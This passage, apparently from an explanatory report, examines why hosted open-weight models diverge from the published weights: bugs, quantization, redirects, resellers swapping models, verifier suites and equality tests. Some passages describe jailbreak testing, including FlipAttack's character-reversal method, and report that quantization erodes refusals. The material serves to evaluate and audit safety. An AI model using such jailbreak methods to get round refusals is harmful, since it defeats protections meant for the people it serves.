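Comparing individual answers can mislead too. In one of Kaya's tests, the 8-bit copies received a different verdict than their originals did on 3% to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate of harmful answers hardly changed. A tester should therefore compare rates over many prompts. Kaya recommends 8-bit copies where memory allows, because none of them shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either of the two models tested with it, but Kaya still advises testing each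 4-bit copy against its original.

A person can also run an unaltered file at reduced precision. Inference engines cache intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a conversation and can quantize this cache to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that refusals broke down at 6 bits for a Qwen model, at 4 bits for Mistral-7B, and only at 2 bits for Llama and Gemma models.

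## How do hosted open models come to differ from the published weights?

Most people who use the largest open models rent access to them, since few can afford hardware like the 16 data-centre GPUs that Kimi K2 needs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the same number for a newer model, Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights.

A rented model can depart from the published one for reasons that run from honest mistakes to fraud.

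| Cause | Does the host still run the published weights? | Does the host usually know? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings or limits | Yes | Not always |
| Template errors | Yes | No |
| Faulty inference code | Yes | No |
| Added system prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Quantization | A rounded copy | Yes |
| Openly modified version | No | Yes, and it advertises the change |
| Redirection from an old name | No | Yes, and it announces the change |
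| Deliberate substitution | No | Yes, and it hides the change |

### gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and since

Soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, 32 times on each host, requesting the "high" reasoning level every time. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives the median scores and a second set added five days later, after some hosts had made repairs. The last column of the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and a broader test, in which 100% means that a host matches the copy of the model that Artificial Analysis runs itself.

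| Host | AIME, 15 August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Broader test, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Fireworks | 93.3% | 93.3% | Not listed |
| Nebius | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
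| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so Parasail was one problem behind the leaders and Azure was four behind. Microsoft's Lucas Pickup explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning level, "so all requests defaulted to medium". Azure had been serving the correct weights, and its score rose to 93.3% after the fix.

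Willison found no explanation for Amazon's low score on the mathematics test. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's service also trailed the leading hosts by 6.3 points on GPQA and 4.9 on IFBench, so the low score probably wasn't a quirk of that one test.

By November 2026 Amazon had the highest figure of the 15 hosts listed, and Together AI, once level with the leaders, had the second lowest. The two tests measure different things, though. AIME involves no tools and only short questions. The newer index gives equal weight to tool calls, hard academic questions and questions about roughly 100,000 tokens of documents. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched it in August, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-call test, against 37% for the firm's own copy, because hosts read and format tool calls differently. A host with that result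 and a perfect match on the other two tests would score

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{22}{37} + 1 + 1\right) \approx 86\%$$

A fault of that size in handling tool calls could therefore explain most, but not all, of a shortfall like Together AI's.

Artificial Analysis also found hosts on which gpt-oss-120b produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested level, much as it had on Azure a year earlier. With GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the main problem was a cap on the length of responses. A reasoning model writes out its working first, so a low cap can stop it before it reaches an answer. On the hard academic questions, the hosts with the lowest caps scored at most half as much as the firm's own copy. The tokens before the cut-off could still have been exactly what the published weights would produce. Most hosts of a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the reference,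 so large differences between hosts aren't inevitable.

The index can't detect a host's wrong default temperature because Artificial Analysis sets the temperature itself, using the developer's recommended value or, for reasoning models without one, 0.6. Customers who leave the setting out get the host's default. Suppose the model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, the second token's chance is 2.5%, so a host that defaults to 1 instead of 0.6 makes that token four times as likely. The same happens throughout the text wherever the probabilities are similar.

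### Three bugs in Kimi K2's tool calls

To call a tool, a model has to write the request in the exact format it learned in training, and the host's software has to parse it. The engineer who debugged Kimi K2 for vLLM found faults in both steps.

The engineer's first counts, 218 valid calls on vLLM and 1,286 on Moonshot's service, came from a Moonshot test of 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's service, the model answered 2,679 of them without a tool and made no invalid calls. When run from the downloaded files on vLLM, it answered 3,705 without a tool and attempted 248 calls.

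The biggest fault was the missing marker for the model's turn. Software that applies a chat template can add this marker with the `add_generation_prompt` option. As a security measure, vLLM passes along only the options that a template function names explicitly. Moonshot's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM dropped it without warning. The model then received a conversation that ended with the user's message, and it continued with plain text instead of replying. Moonshot fixed its side by naming the option in the published files, and the engineer proposed a matching change to vLLM.

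A second fault appeared in conversations that already contained tool calls. The text in a tool-call message is often empty, and vLLM converted this empty text into a list with one empty item. Moonshot's template was written for plain text, so it copied the list's programming notation, including its brackets, into the prompt. Moonshot rewrote the template to accept both forms.

The third fault was in the code that reads the model's output. Kimi K2 should label its tool calls in the style `functions.search:2`. When an earlier message from another system had a label like `search:0`, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote `search:2`. vLLM looked for the tool's name after the full stop, so it discarded the whole call when the label had none. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming old labels before the model reads them, and Moonshot advises other hosts to do the same. Fixing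 the first two faults also made the model produce fewer bad labels.

After the repairs, the model attempted 1,325 calls, close to the number on Moonshot's service. The results table lists 1,007 as valid, although the accompanying text gives 971. About a quarter still failed, whereas none had failed on Moonshot's service. In some of the failures, the model called a tool that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's Enforcer blocks this by limiting which tokens the model can choose. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, so a host with the right weights and a corrected template would still have fallen short of Moonshot's results.

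The post also reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, because 3,997 of the 4,000 requests ran to completion. The counts from the first, broken run also add up to 3,997. A host that only watched for failed requests would have seen no difference between the two runs.

### Added instructions, fewer bits and compressed copies

A host can also change a model's behaviour on purpose by putting its own system prompt ahead of the customer's. The best-documented incidents involve a closed model on its developer's own platform. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three occasions in 2025 when rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. The host of an open model could also change its system prompt without changing the weights.

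Quantization reduces the memory a host needs to run a model, and some hosts disclose when they use it. Together AI gives the precision of many models in its *Changelog* (2026) when it adds them. For example, it lists Muse Spark Open in a 4-bit format, while Artificial Analysis runs its reference copy at 16 bits. Customers can therefore learn that the copies differ, but not how much accuracy the 4-bit copy loses. The April 2026 entries for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 don't give a precision. In its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis lists quantization among the limitations of its speed and price comparisons and says it is still "moving towards full disclosure".

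A 4-bit label doesn't always mean the host changed anything. OpenAI published most of gpt-oss-120b's weights at about 4 bits, so a host that serves them that way is serving the original. Together AI added Kimi K3.1 Pro in a 4-bit format on 5 November 2026. To tell whether that is the same precision as the version that ranked highly in October, a customer would need to know which precision Moonshot was serving then.

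A host's declared precision is also not a good guide to how far its model departs from the original. Wu and colleagues sent 12 prompts, 50 times each, to DeepSeek's official service and six other hosts of its models, and compared how often each short answer came back. Their measure of difference was about zero when they compared the official service with itself. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.57 for the six other hosts, all more than chance would explain. DeepInfra, the only host whose label specified 8-bit weights, was the closest to the official service. The test can't show why the others differed more.

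These differences were only weakly related to the hosts' scores on GPQA. On Terminal-Bench, one host, DigitalOcean, passed 82.6% of the tasks that needed the least output from the model and 13.6% of those that needed the most. Its longer texts also sometimes strayed further from what the official model would write than any other host's did. Wu and colleagues suggest that such lapses have more chances to cause a failure in long tasks. The evidence for this is weak, because longer tasks tend to be harder anyway and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison hosts did not widen steadily with task length.

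Some companies sell an altered model openly. CompactifAI specialises in compressed models, and in a June 2025 press release quoted by Willison, it promised versions that "retain original accuracy" and run 4 to 12 times faster. OpenAI had not yet released gpt-oss, so the promise was not about this copy in particular. Still, a customer who took it at face value would have expected about 28 correct answers out of 30 in the first AIME test, and CompactifAI's median run produced 11 (36.7%).

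### Old names that lead to new models

Hosts regularly retire models, and some send requests for a retired model to a newer one. At Together AI, a request for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` goes to `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`, which has twice as many weights. Together AI's *Deprecations* lists this redirect and describes the new model as "Same lineage, upgraded version". A customer whose program still uses the old name can easily miss the change, because the program keeps working.

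Together AI's policy lets it redirect requests after three days' notice if the new model is a close relative that behaves much like the old one. If behaviour, price or benchmark results change substantially, the company is supposed to give two weeks' notice and let customers switch themselves, since "a silent redirect would be misleading". Doubling the number of weights would normally change benchmark results substantially, so the Mistral redirect seems to belong in the second group. Customers who need the original model can rent a dedicated endpoint for it.

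The table lists active redirects from Kimi K2 to Kimi K2-0905 and from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V3.1. But further down, Together AI records that it removed both newer models from its shared service in March and May 2026. Even a careful reader might not learn which model answers a request for Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V3.

Other hosts also redirect requests for a retired model to a newer one. Cloudflare told customers in *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) that requests for Kimi K2.5 would go to Kimi K2.6 from 30 May, at a higher price. Together AI withdrew Kimi K2.5 from its shared service the same month and did not list a redirect. The lack of a redirect is less convenient for a business, but a researcher finds out straight away that the model has gone.

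In January 2026 the web host mittwald went further and replaced one developer's model with another's. The user martin-helmich wrote on the issue tracker of Drupal, a program for building websites, that mittwald was redirecting requests for Qwen3-Coder-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to Devstral Small 2, from the French company Mistral. He saw "no immediate urgency" but asked for an update to Drupal's mittwald plug-in so that it would show which models customers were really using.

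### Resellers that may sell a different model

Redirects like these are public. The strongest evidence of hidden swaps comes from unofficial resellers, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls "shadow APIs". These services sell access to well-known models through their own accounts, don't say where they send the requests, and serve countries that the developers exclude. The researchers found 17 of them by searching the code behind scientific papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of them, and four had shut down before the researchers wrote up their results.

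Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular resellers, which they label A, E and H. Six were closed models from OpenAI and Google, and two were DeepSeek models with public weights. The researchers identified the model behind each service with LLMmap, a program that sends a set of questions and picks the closest match from a list of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model the reseller advertised.

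| Model on sale | Closest match | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason first | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older version | A |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | H |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | H |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
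| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |

Chance errors can't explain so many mismatches. When the researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they had built, it wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the claimed model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. LLMmap missed a swapped model 5% of the time.

Individual matches are less certain. In the last three rows of the table, the closest match is a larger or newer model than the one on sale, which a cheating reseller would have little reason to supply. The GPT-5 result is also odd, because if resellers A and E were really using GLM-4-9B, their AIME scores should have been far below OpenAI's, but they were only 2 to 8 points lower. LLMmap can only return models on its list, so it may have returned the nearest entry for a model that wasn't there. The resellers might also have used different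 models at different times.

The case against reseller H over GPT-4o-mini is stronger. Reseller H charged 9% more than OpenAI, but the model it served most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy on the AIME fell sharply. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on GPQA, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%, but only 3.3% on the AIME, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. A customer who checked only GPQA would probably not have noticed the swap.

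A correct match does not guarantee the same performance either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three resellers, but the model scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Because the three resellers' scores were nearly identical, a shared cause seems more likely than three separate decisions. The resellers may have a common supplier or a common fault in how they pass on requests. Most of the 17 services run on the same open-source software or a version derived from it.

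The researchers did not ask the resellers for an explanation, because the resellers might then have changed what they served. The results therefore show that customers often did not get the service they had paid for, but they do not show what each operator intended.

### Effects on research and safety tests

Papers often report results for a named model without saying who hosted it. Anyone who tested gpt-oss-120b at "high" reasoning effort on Azure before the repair in August 2025 was testing it at "medium". Someone who now tests Mistral 7B through Together AI's shared service may be testing Ministral 3 14B. In both cases, readers would attribute the published score to the named model's weights.

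Zhang and colleagues began with papers from two major conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which called at least one unofficial reseller. A wider search brought the number of papers using resellers to 187, of which 116 had passed peer review. The researchers estimate that repeating the experiments in 30% of the 187 papers would cost between $115,000 and $140,000. That isn't much money for a whole field, but it is harder to know which papers to repeat, because four of the resellers no longer exist and the others may have changed what they serve.

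Safety results can be wrong in either direction. Zhang and colleagues tried several jailbreaks on three of the models and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). One jailbreak, FlipAttack, disguises a request by reversing its characters. On 100 harmful requests, it scored 0.90 against Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google but about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that the model resisted the attack better than it does. The resellers' version may have been less capable rather than safer, since a garbled or useless answer also gets a low score.

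With GPT-5-mini and a different jailbreak, reseller A's score was 0.04, twice the official score of 0.02, but the model resisted the attack almost completely on both services.

Honest hosts can also get different safety results from the same model, as the engine comparison by Pape and colleagues suggested. Durner ran security tests on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open model, using two combinations of GPU and inference engine, and some results differed by 10 percentage points or more.

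Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers use the developer's own service when they can. Those who can't should publish the endpoint's full address, the model version it claims to serve and the dates of access. They should also repeat a few identity checks every day or every few thousand requests, and keep the raw responses. If a host later admits to a fault, as Microsoft did, other researchers can then work out which results it affected.

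## What do developers' test suites for hosts check?

Anyone who rents an open model needs to know which hosts run it properly. Moonshot, whose Kimi K2 made far fewer tool calls when an engineer ran it from the downloaded files, published a test for hosts in 2025. OpenAI offers one for gpt-oss, and several independent groups also score hosts. Most of these tests give an endpoint a set of tasks and compare the results with a reference. They measure how well the endpoint works but don't identify which weights it runs.

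### The K2 Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a host 4,000 fixed requests, each with a conversation and a list of tools that the model may call. Moonshot sent the same requests to its own service and recorded whether the model called a tool or answered directly. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version for an open-source testing toolkit, includes a sample request in which the user shares text from screenshots of a wallpaper app and a shop, and the model can search the web or fetch pages. Moonshot's service used neither tool, so a host whose model runs a search does not match the record.

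Let $TP$ be the number of requests on which both services call a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the host does, and $FN$ the number on which only Moonshot's service does. Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

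Suppose that, out of 2,000 requests, Moonshot's service calls a tool on 1,000, the host calls one on 950, and both do so on 900. Then $FP = 50$ and $FN = 100$, so precision is 94.7%, recall is 90%, and F1 is 1,800/1,950, or about 0.92. The two services disagree on 150 requests, although their totals differ by only 50.

The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's calls that fit the format each tool requires. For example, the search tool in EvalScope's sample needs a list of queries, so a call without one fails. If 931 of the host's 950 calls fit, its schema accuracy is 98%.

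Even the genuine model doesn't get an F1 of 100%, because its decisions vary from run to run. When Moonshot reran its own service, F1 averaged 76% for the reasoning model K2 Thinking and 84% for K2-0905, an update of the original Kimi K2. Moonshot set the pass marks a little below the lowest of these runs, at 73% and 80%. An F1 of 76% means that two runs of K2 Thinking, with about 1,960 tool calls each, share roughly 1,490 of them. The official service's decisions therefore differ between runs on nearly a quarter of the requests.

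Pass marks chosen this way keep false alarms rare, but to estimate how often the test catches an altered model, Moonshot would also have to test copies that it had altered on purpose. The pass mark for K2 Thinking is also not far above the score of about 66% that a badly broken endpoint would get if it called a tool on all 4,000 requests.

Moonshot's results for 15 November 2025 cover both models. It published exact F1 scores only for the hosts that failed.

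| Host | K2-0905: F1 (pass mark 80%) | K2-0905: valid calls | K2 Thinking: F1 (pass mark 73%) | K2 Thinking: valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Reference | 100% | Reference | 100% |
| Moonshot Turbo | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| Infinigence | Pass | 100% | Pass | 99.9% |
| SiliconFlow | Pass | 99.8% | Pass | 99.0% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 100% | Pass | 86.9% |
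| Novita | Pass | 100% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | Pass | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| AtlasCloud | Pass | 72.4% | Pass | 95.7% |
| Together AI | Pass | 72.0% | Pass | 84.6% |
| vLLM (engine) | Pass | 76.0% | Pass | 87.2% |
| SGLang (engine) | Pass | 73.1% | Pass | 95.5% |
| Volcengine | Pass | 72.9% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Baseten | Pass | 72.5% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | Not listed | Not listed |
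| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | Not listed | Not listed |
| GMICloud | Not listed | Not listed | Pass | 95.9% |
| Parasail | Not listed | Not listed | Pass | 87.1% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | Not listed | Pass | 85.8% |

The two measures detect different faults. Every tool call that K2-0905 made on Groq was valid, but the model often called a tool when Moonshot's own service did not, or failed to call one when Moonshot's service did. On Chutes, K2 Thinking called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, almost twice as often as on Moonshot's service.

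On four hosts of K2-0905, between 72% and 73% of calls were valid, close to the results for the unmodified engines vLLM and SGLang. These hosts were probably running one of those engines without enforcing the correct output format. Moonshot AI uses its Enforcer to do this on its own service and advises other hosts to add an equivalent.

In an earlier round, Moonshot compared each host's totals with its own instead of checking request by request. According to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an automated summary of the project, Novita scored 92.9% on that measure, Groq 89.4%, Nebius 70.5%, Chutes 49.1% and AtlasCloud 48.9%. By November, Chutes and AtlasCloud made acceptable decisions with K2-0905, though AtlasCloud still produced many invalid calls. Groq fell from near the top to a failing score. Its service may have got worse, or the old measure may have missed the problem, since a host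 can have totals similar to Moonshot's while making calls on different requests.

A host could also do well with one model and worse with another. On the same day, 100% of DeepInfra's calls were valid with K2-0905, compared with 86.9% with K2 Thinking.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot released a broader suite in April 2026 with its model Kimi K2.6. According to the Kimi blog, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores after the release of K2 Thinking, many of which came from wrong sampling settings. On its own service, Moonshot began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. Large differences between hosts remained on another benchmark, so Moonshot put together six checks.

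| Check | Fault it is meant to expose | Score on Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification of settings | An interface that doesn't enforce the required settings | Must pass in full before the rest |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | A broken path for images, found in five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro, questions about varied images | Faulty preparation of images before the model receives them | 78.8 |
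| AIME 2025, with very long answers | Cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss | 98.4 |
| The K2 tool-call test | Wrong decisions to call a tool, and malformed calls | Published separately |
| SWE-bench, programming tasks | Failures in a complete coding job | Not published |

The AIME score averages 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, or 960 answers, of which about 15 were wrong. If the answers are independent, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so a host that scored 95 would stand out. Moonshot allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer, and a host that cuts off long answers will probably lose points on this test too.

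The full suite took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each. A host of Kimi K2 needs that much hardware anyway, so it can reasonably run the suite before opening an endpoint or after a major update. The suite is much too slow for hourly monitoring, and Moonshot has asked for ideas for lighter tests of agents. Outsiders can run only five of the checks because Moonshot did not release the SWE-bench part, which depends on an isolated environment for running code.

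Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test models so that they can find faults before customers do, and it works with the developers of vLLM, SGLang and a third engine, KTransformers, to fix bugs in the engines themselves. It promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but as of 13 November 2026 the announcement still described this as a plan and gave scores only for Moonshot's own service. The older project's page now sends readers to the new suite but still shows the November 2025 tables for individual hosts.

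### Suites for other open models

"Verifying gpt-oss implementations", a guide in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* collection, warns that getting the models to perform as expected may take some time. Willison (2025) notes in *TIL* that OpenAI published a set of tests with the models. He tried running them on a MacBook against LM Studio, a program for running models locally, so people who aren't hosts can use them too.

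Meta's toolkit Llama Stack includes tests that anyone can run against hosts including Fireworks, Together AI, Groq and Cerebras to see whether they implement the same interface and behave consistently. A separate project, *Vendor Verifier*, applies Moonshot's F1 and schema measures to other models. Users have to supply baseline answers from a service they trust, so the reliability of the result depends on which service they choose.

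### Independent scoreboards

Moonshot compares hosts with its own service. Artificial Analysis compares them with its own copy of the model, which it sets up following the developer's instructions, and it publishes the commands it uses. Its list of set-ups gives the GPUs, engine and precision for each model. For three of the six models, it also gives a shortened commit identifier, so a reader can find the same files. For the other three, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, it names only the repository, whose contents can change.

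Under Artificial Analysis's current method, a host answers 500 tool-calling tasks three times, 250 hard academic questions 10 times and 25 questions about long documents 25 times, for 4,625 results in all. A host counts as matching the reference if the 95% confidence interval around its score includes 100%. In November 2026 the firm raised the number of repeats on long documents from 10 to 25. The extra repeats reduce random variation in the score, but the long-document test still covers only 25 questions.

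Running the reference independently removes the developer's commercial interest from the comparison, but it also exposes the reference to any bug in the chosen engine. For example, Artificial Analysis had to apply a fix to SGLang's tool-call parser for its copy of Muse Spark Open. If it had run K2-0905 on vLLM as Moonshot tested it in November 2025, a quarter of the reference's tool calls would have been invalid, and a host with working software would have appeared to beat the model it was serving. DeepSeek's own service does score slightly above Artificial Analysis's copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

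OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, uses quality measurements to choose between them. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, introduced a hand-picked list of hosts for five models. To be listed, a host had to make accurate tool calls, use tools about as often as its competitors, and not appear on too many customers' lists of hosts to avoid. Clark wrote that OpenRouter did not believe any of its hosts had ever reduced quality on purpose. That judgment covers business partners OpenRouter speaks to regularly, not the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested.

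In March 2026 OpenRouter replaced the fixed list with automatic ranking for any request that includes tools. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that, in the first results, the share of requests with a faulty tool call fell by 88% for the open model GLM-5 and by 80% for GLM-4.7, from about 8% to nearer 1%. For gpt-oss-120b it fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. DeepSeek V3.2's score on a simulated airline help desk rose from 69% to 74%. These figures compare OpenRouter's old choice of hosts with its new one, so they show how much a customer can gain by switching hosts for the same model.

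According to its current documentation, *Auto Exacto*, OpenRouter checks the format of tool calls in real traffic and runs two benchmarks on each endpoint, the GPQA science questions and the airline help desk test. OpenRouter moves an endpoint down the list if the endpoint's score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline. The baseline is the median score of all the endpoints serving that model over roughly the first 21 days of testing. OpenRouter publishes the scores on each model's page.

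Comparing hosts with one another doesn't require a trusted copy of the model, but a bug that most hosts share lowers the baseline too. The threshold may also be lenient because it is based on scores from just after a model's launch, when Oliva observes that hosts differ most. Suppose scores in the first three weeks have a median of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, which puts the threshold at 60. If most hosts then fix their software and reach 76, a host that still scores 62 stays on the list.

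Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, come closest to testing the model's identity. They send 1,024 fixed prompts to an endpoint and measure how far its token probabilities are from those of the developer's own service. They turn the distance $D$ into a fidelity score,

$$F = 100\left(1 - \frac{D}{Z}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a scaling constant and $D$ is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. A score of at least 99.5 earns the label "faithful", and one below 95 "quantized or modified". The project covers 78 endpoints from 33 companies and repeats the comparison every week.

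For gpt-oss-120b, 13 endpoints averaged 99.7. The other six averaged 92.1 and scored 9 points lower on the AIME. Their hosts label these six as 8-bit or "Turbo" versions, although Gao and colleagues present the result as detection of undisclosed quantization. The cause of the lower scores is uncertain. Most of the published weights are already at about 4 bits, so storing them at 8 bits instead of 16 loses little, and these cheaper endpoints may differ in other ways.

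The choice of reference is another weakness. Gao and colleagues used Cerebras's endpoint as the reference for gpt-oss-120b, but in November 2026 Artificial Analysis found that this endpoint scored only 92% as high as Artificial Analysis's own copy of the model. The highest AIME score in Token Arena's table is 51%, while most hosts reached 93% in August 2025 at the "high" reasoning level, so Token Arena's endpoints probably used much less reasoning. The paper also gives the largest AIME gap between endpoints as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another.

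Oliva found that quantization alone had no measurable effect on tool calls, and attributed most tool-call failures to the software that parses the calls. Token Arena's lower mathematics scores are consistent with this, because a model can write a valid tool call and still make more mistakes in a long calculation.

### Objections to the suites

Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, because it also sells access to the models being tested. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents new results for hosts and also promotes the company's own service as a "major performance boost" for tool calls. The test requests once favoured Moonshot too, because some contained the malformed labels that only its own service repaired. Moonshot later corrected those labels in the test set.

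But anyone can rerun the published half of the test, and the results don't look rigged. Ten of the 12 outside hosts passed the check of K2-0905's decisions about whether to call a tool, and five made only valid calls. The more serious problem is that a host's F1 score rises when its model agrees with Moonshot's service, whether or not the service's decision was sensible. A host would lose points if its model searched the web when it needed to and Moonshot's did not. That is appropriate for a test of whether two services match, but customers shouldn't read the score as a measure of quality.

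Publishing a test's questions could also help hosts cheat. EvalScope distributes 2,000 of Moonshot's requests together with the official decisions. Wu and colleagues point out that a host could pass such a test by checking each request against the public list and sending only the matches to the genuine model. Moonshot keeps the other 2,000 requests private, and a host that did much better on the public half would look suspicious. But the host receives the private requests whenever Moonshot runs the test, so Wu and colleagues expect secrecy only to delay cheating. Token Arena changes its speed-test prompts daily and sends them from machines that aren't identified as its own, but its fidelity test uses a fixed set of prompts.

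A pass also covers only the skills tested. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models across competing hosts. On a simple classification task, all nine hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored 100%. On multi-step mathematics, 11 hosts of the same model ranged from 40% to 75%. One host's copy was close to normal on general knowledge but failed badly at reasoning. More expensive hosts were faster, but the typical correlation between price and accuracy was only 0.05.

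Results also go out of date, though not always quickly. He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 and 43 days, each time looking for the cheapest host that was reliable and within 5 points of the most accurate. Their choice changed in 4 of 17 cases over the first period and 2 of 18 over the second, mostly because hosts' availability had changed or they had left the market. In all nine cases where they could check a host chosen earlier, it was still within 5 points. With a margin of 2 points, about two in nine no longer qualified. A month-old result is therefore useful for avoiding a broken host but less so for detecting a small change.

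Safety is the largest gap. Moonshot's two suites, Artificial Analysis's index and OpenRouter's benchmarks do not test whether a hosted model still refuses dangerous requests. Token Arena's software includes one test for differences in refusals and another for resistance to instructions hidden in documents, but Gao and colleagues report no results from either. Some of the quantized copies that Kadadekar tested kept their text quality while refusing far less often, so a host could pass every published check with such a copy. A developer could easily adapt Moonshot's method to test refusals by replaying a fixed mix of dangerous and harmless requests and calculating F1 on the decision to refuse instead of the decision to call a tool.

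## Can an outsider detect a swapped or altered model from its text alone?

A host can pass a developer's test suite with a cheaper model, as long as that model handles the suite's tasks well enough. Someone who has the published weights can check the host more strictly by running the original model themselves and testing whether the host's answers come from the same probability distribution as its answers.

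$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the host. The tester wants to know whether $P = Q$ but sees only a few hundred answers from each. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so there are about $10^{255}$ possible answers of 50 tokens. Two samples of such answers may have none in common even if the same model wrote both, so the tester learns very little from counting how often each answer appears.

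### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, got around this by measuring how similar answers are. Their test uses a kernel, a function that takes two texts and returns a higher number the more alike they are. The "Hamming" kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

"Red apple" and "red pear" score 1, for example. The test then compares three averages in a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

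$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

The first term is the average similarity between two reference answers, the second between two host answers, and the third between a reference answer and a host answer. If all the answers come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Suppose a tester asks Heron, the invented model from earlier, to name a colour in one word. The reference answers "blue" 90% of the time and "green" 10%, while the host's copy answers "blue" 60% of the time and "green" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, two host answers with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and one of each with probability $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. The MMD is therefore

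$$0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$$

A distance estimated from limited samples is rarely exactly zero, even when the models match, so the tester needs to know how large it gets by chance. Gao and colleagues drew two samples from the reference model, calculated the distance between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. At the 5% level, a host fails if its distance from the reference is larger than 95% of those distances. A tester who can't generate that many reference answers can instead pool the host and reference samples, split them at random many times, and recalculate the distance each time, though this may reduce the test's power.

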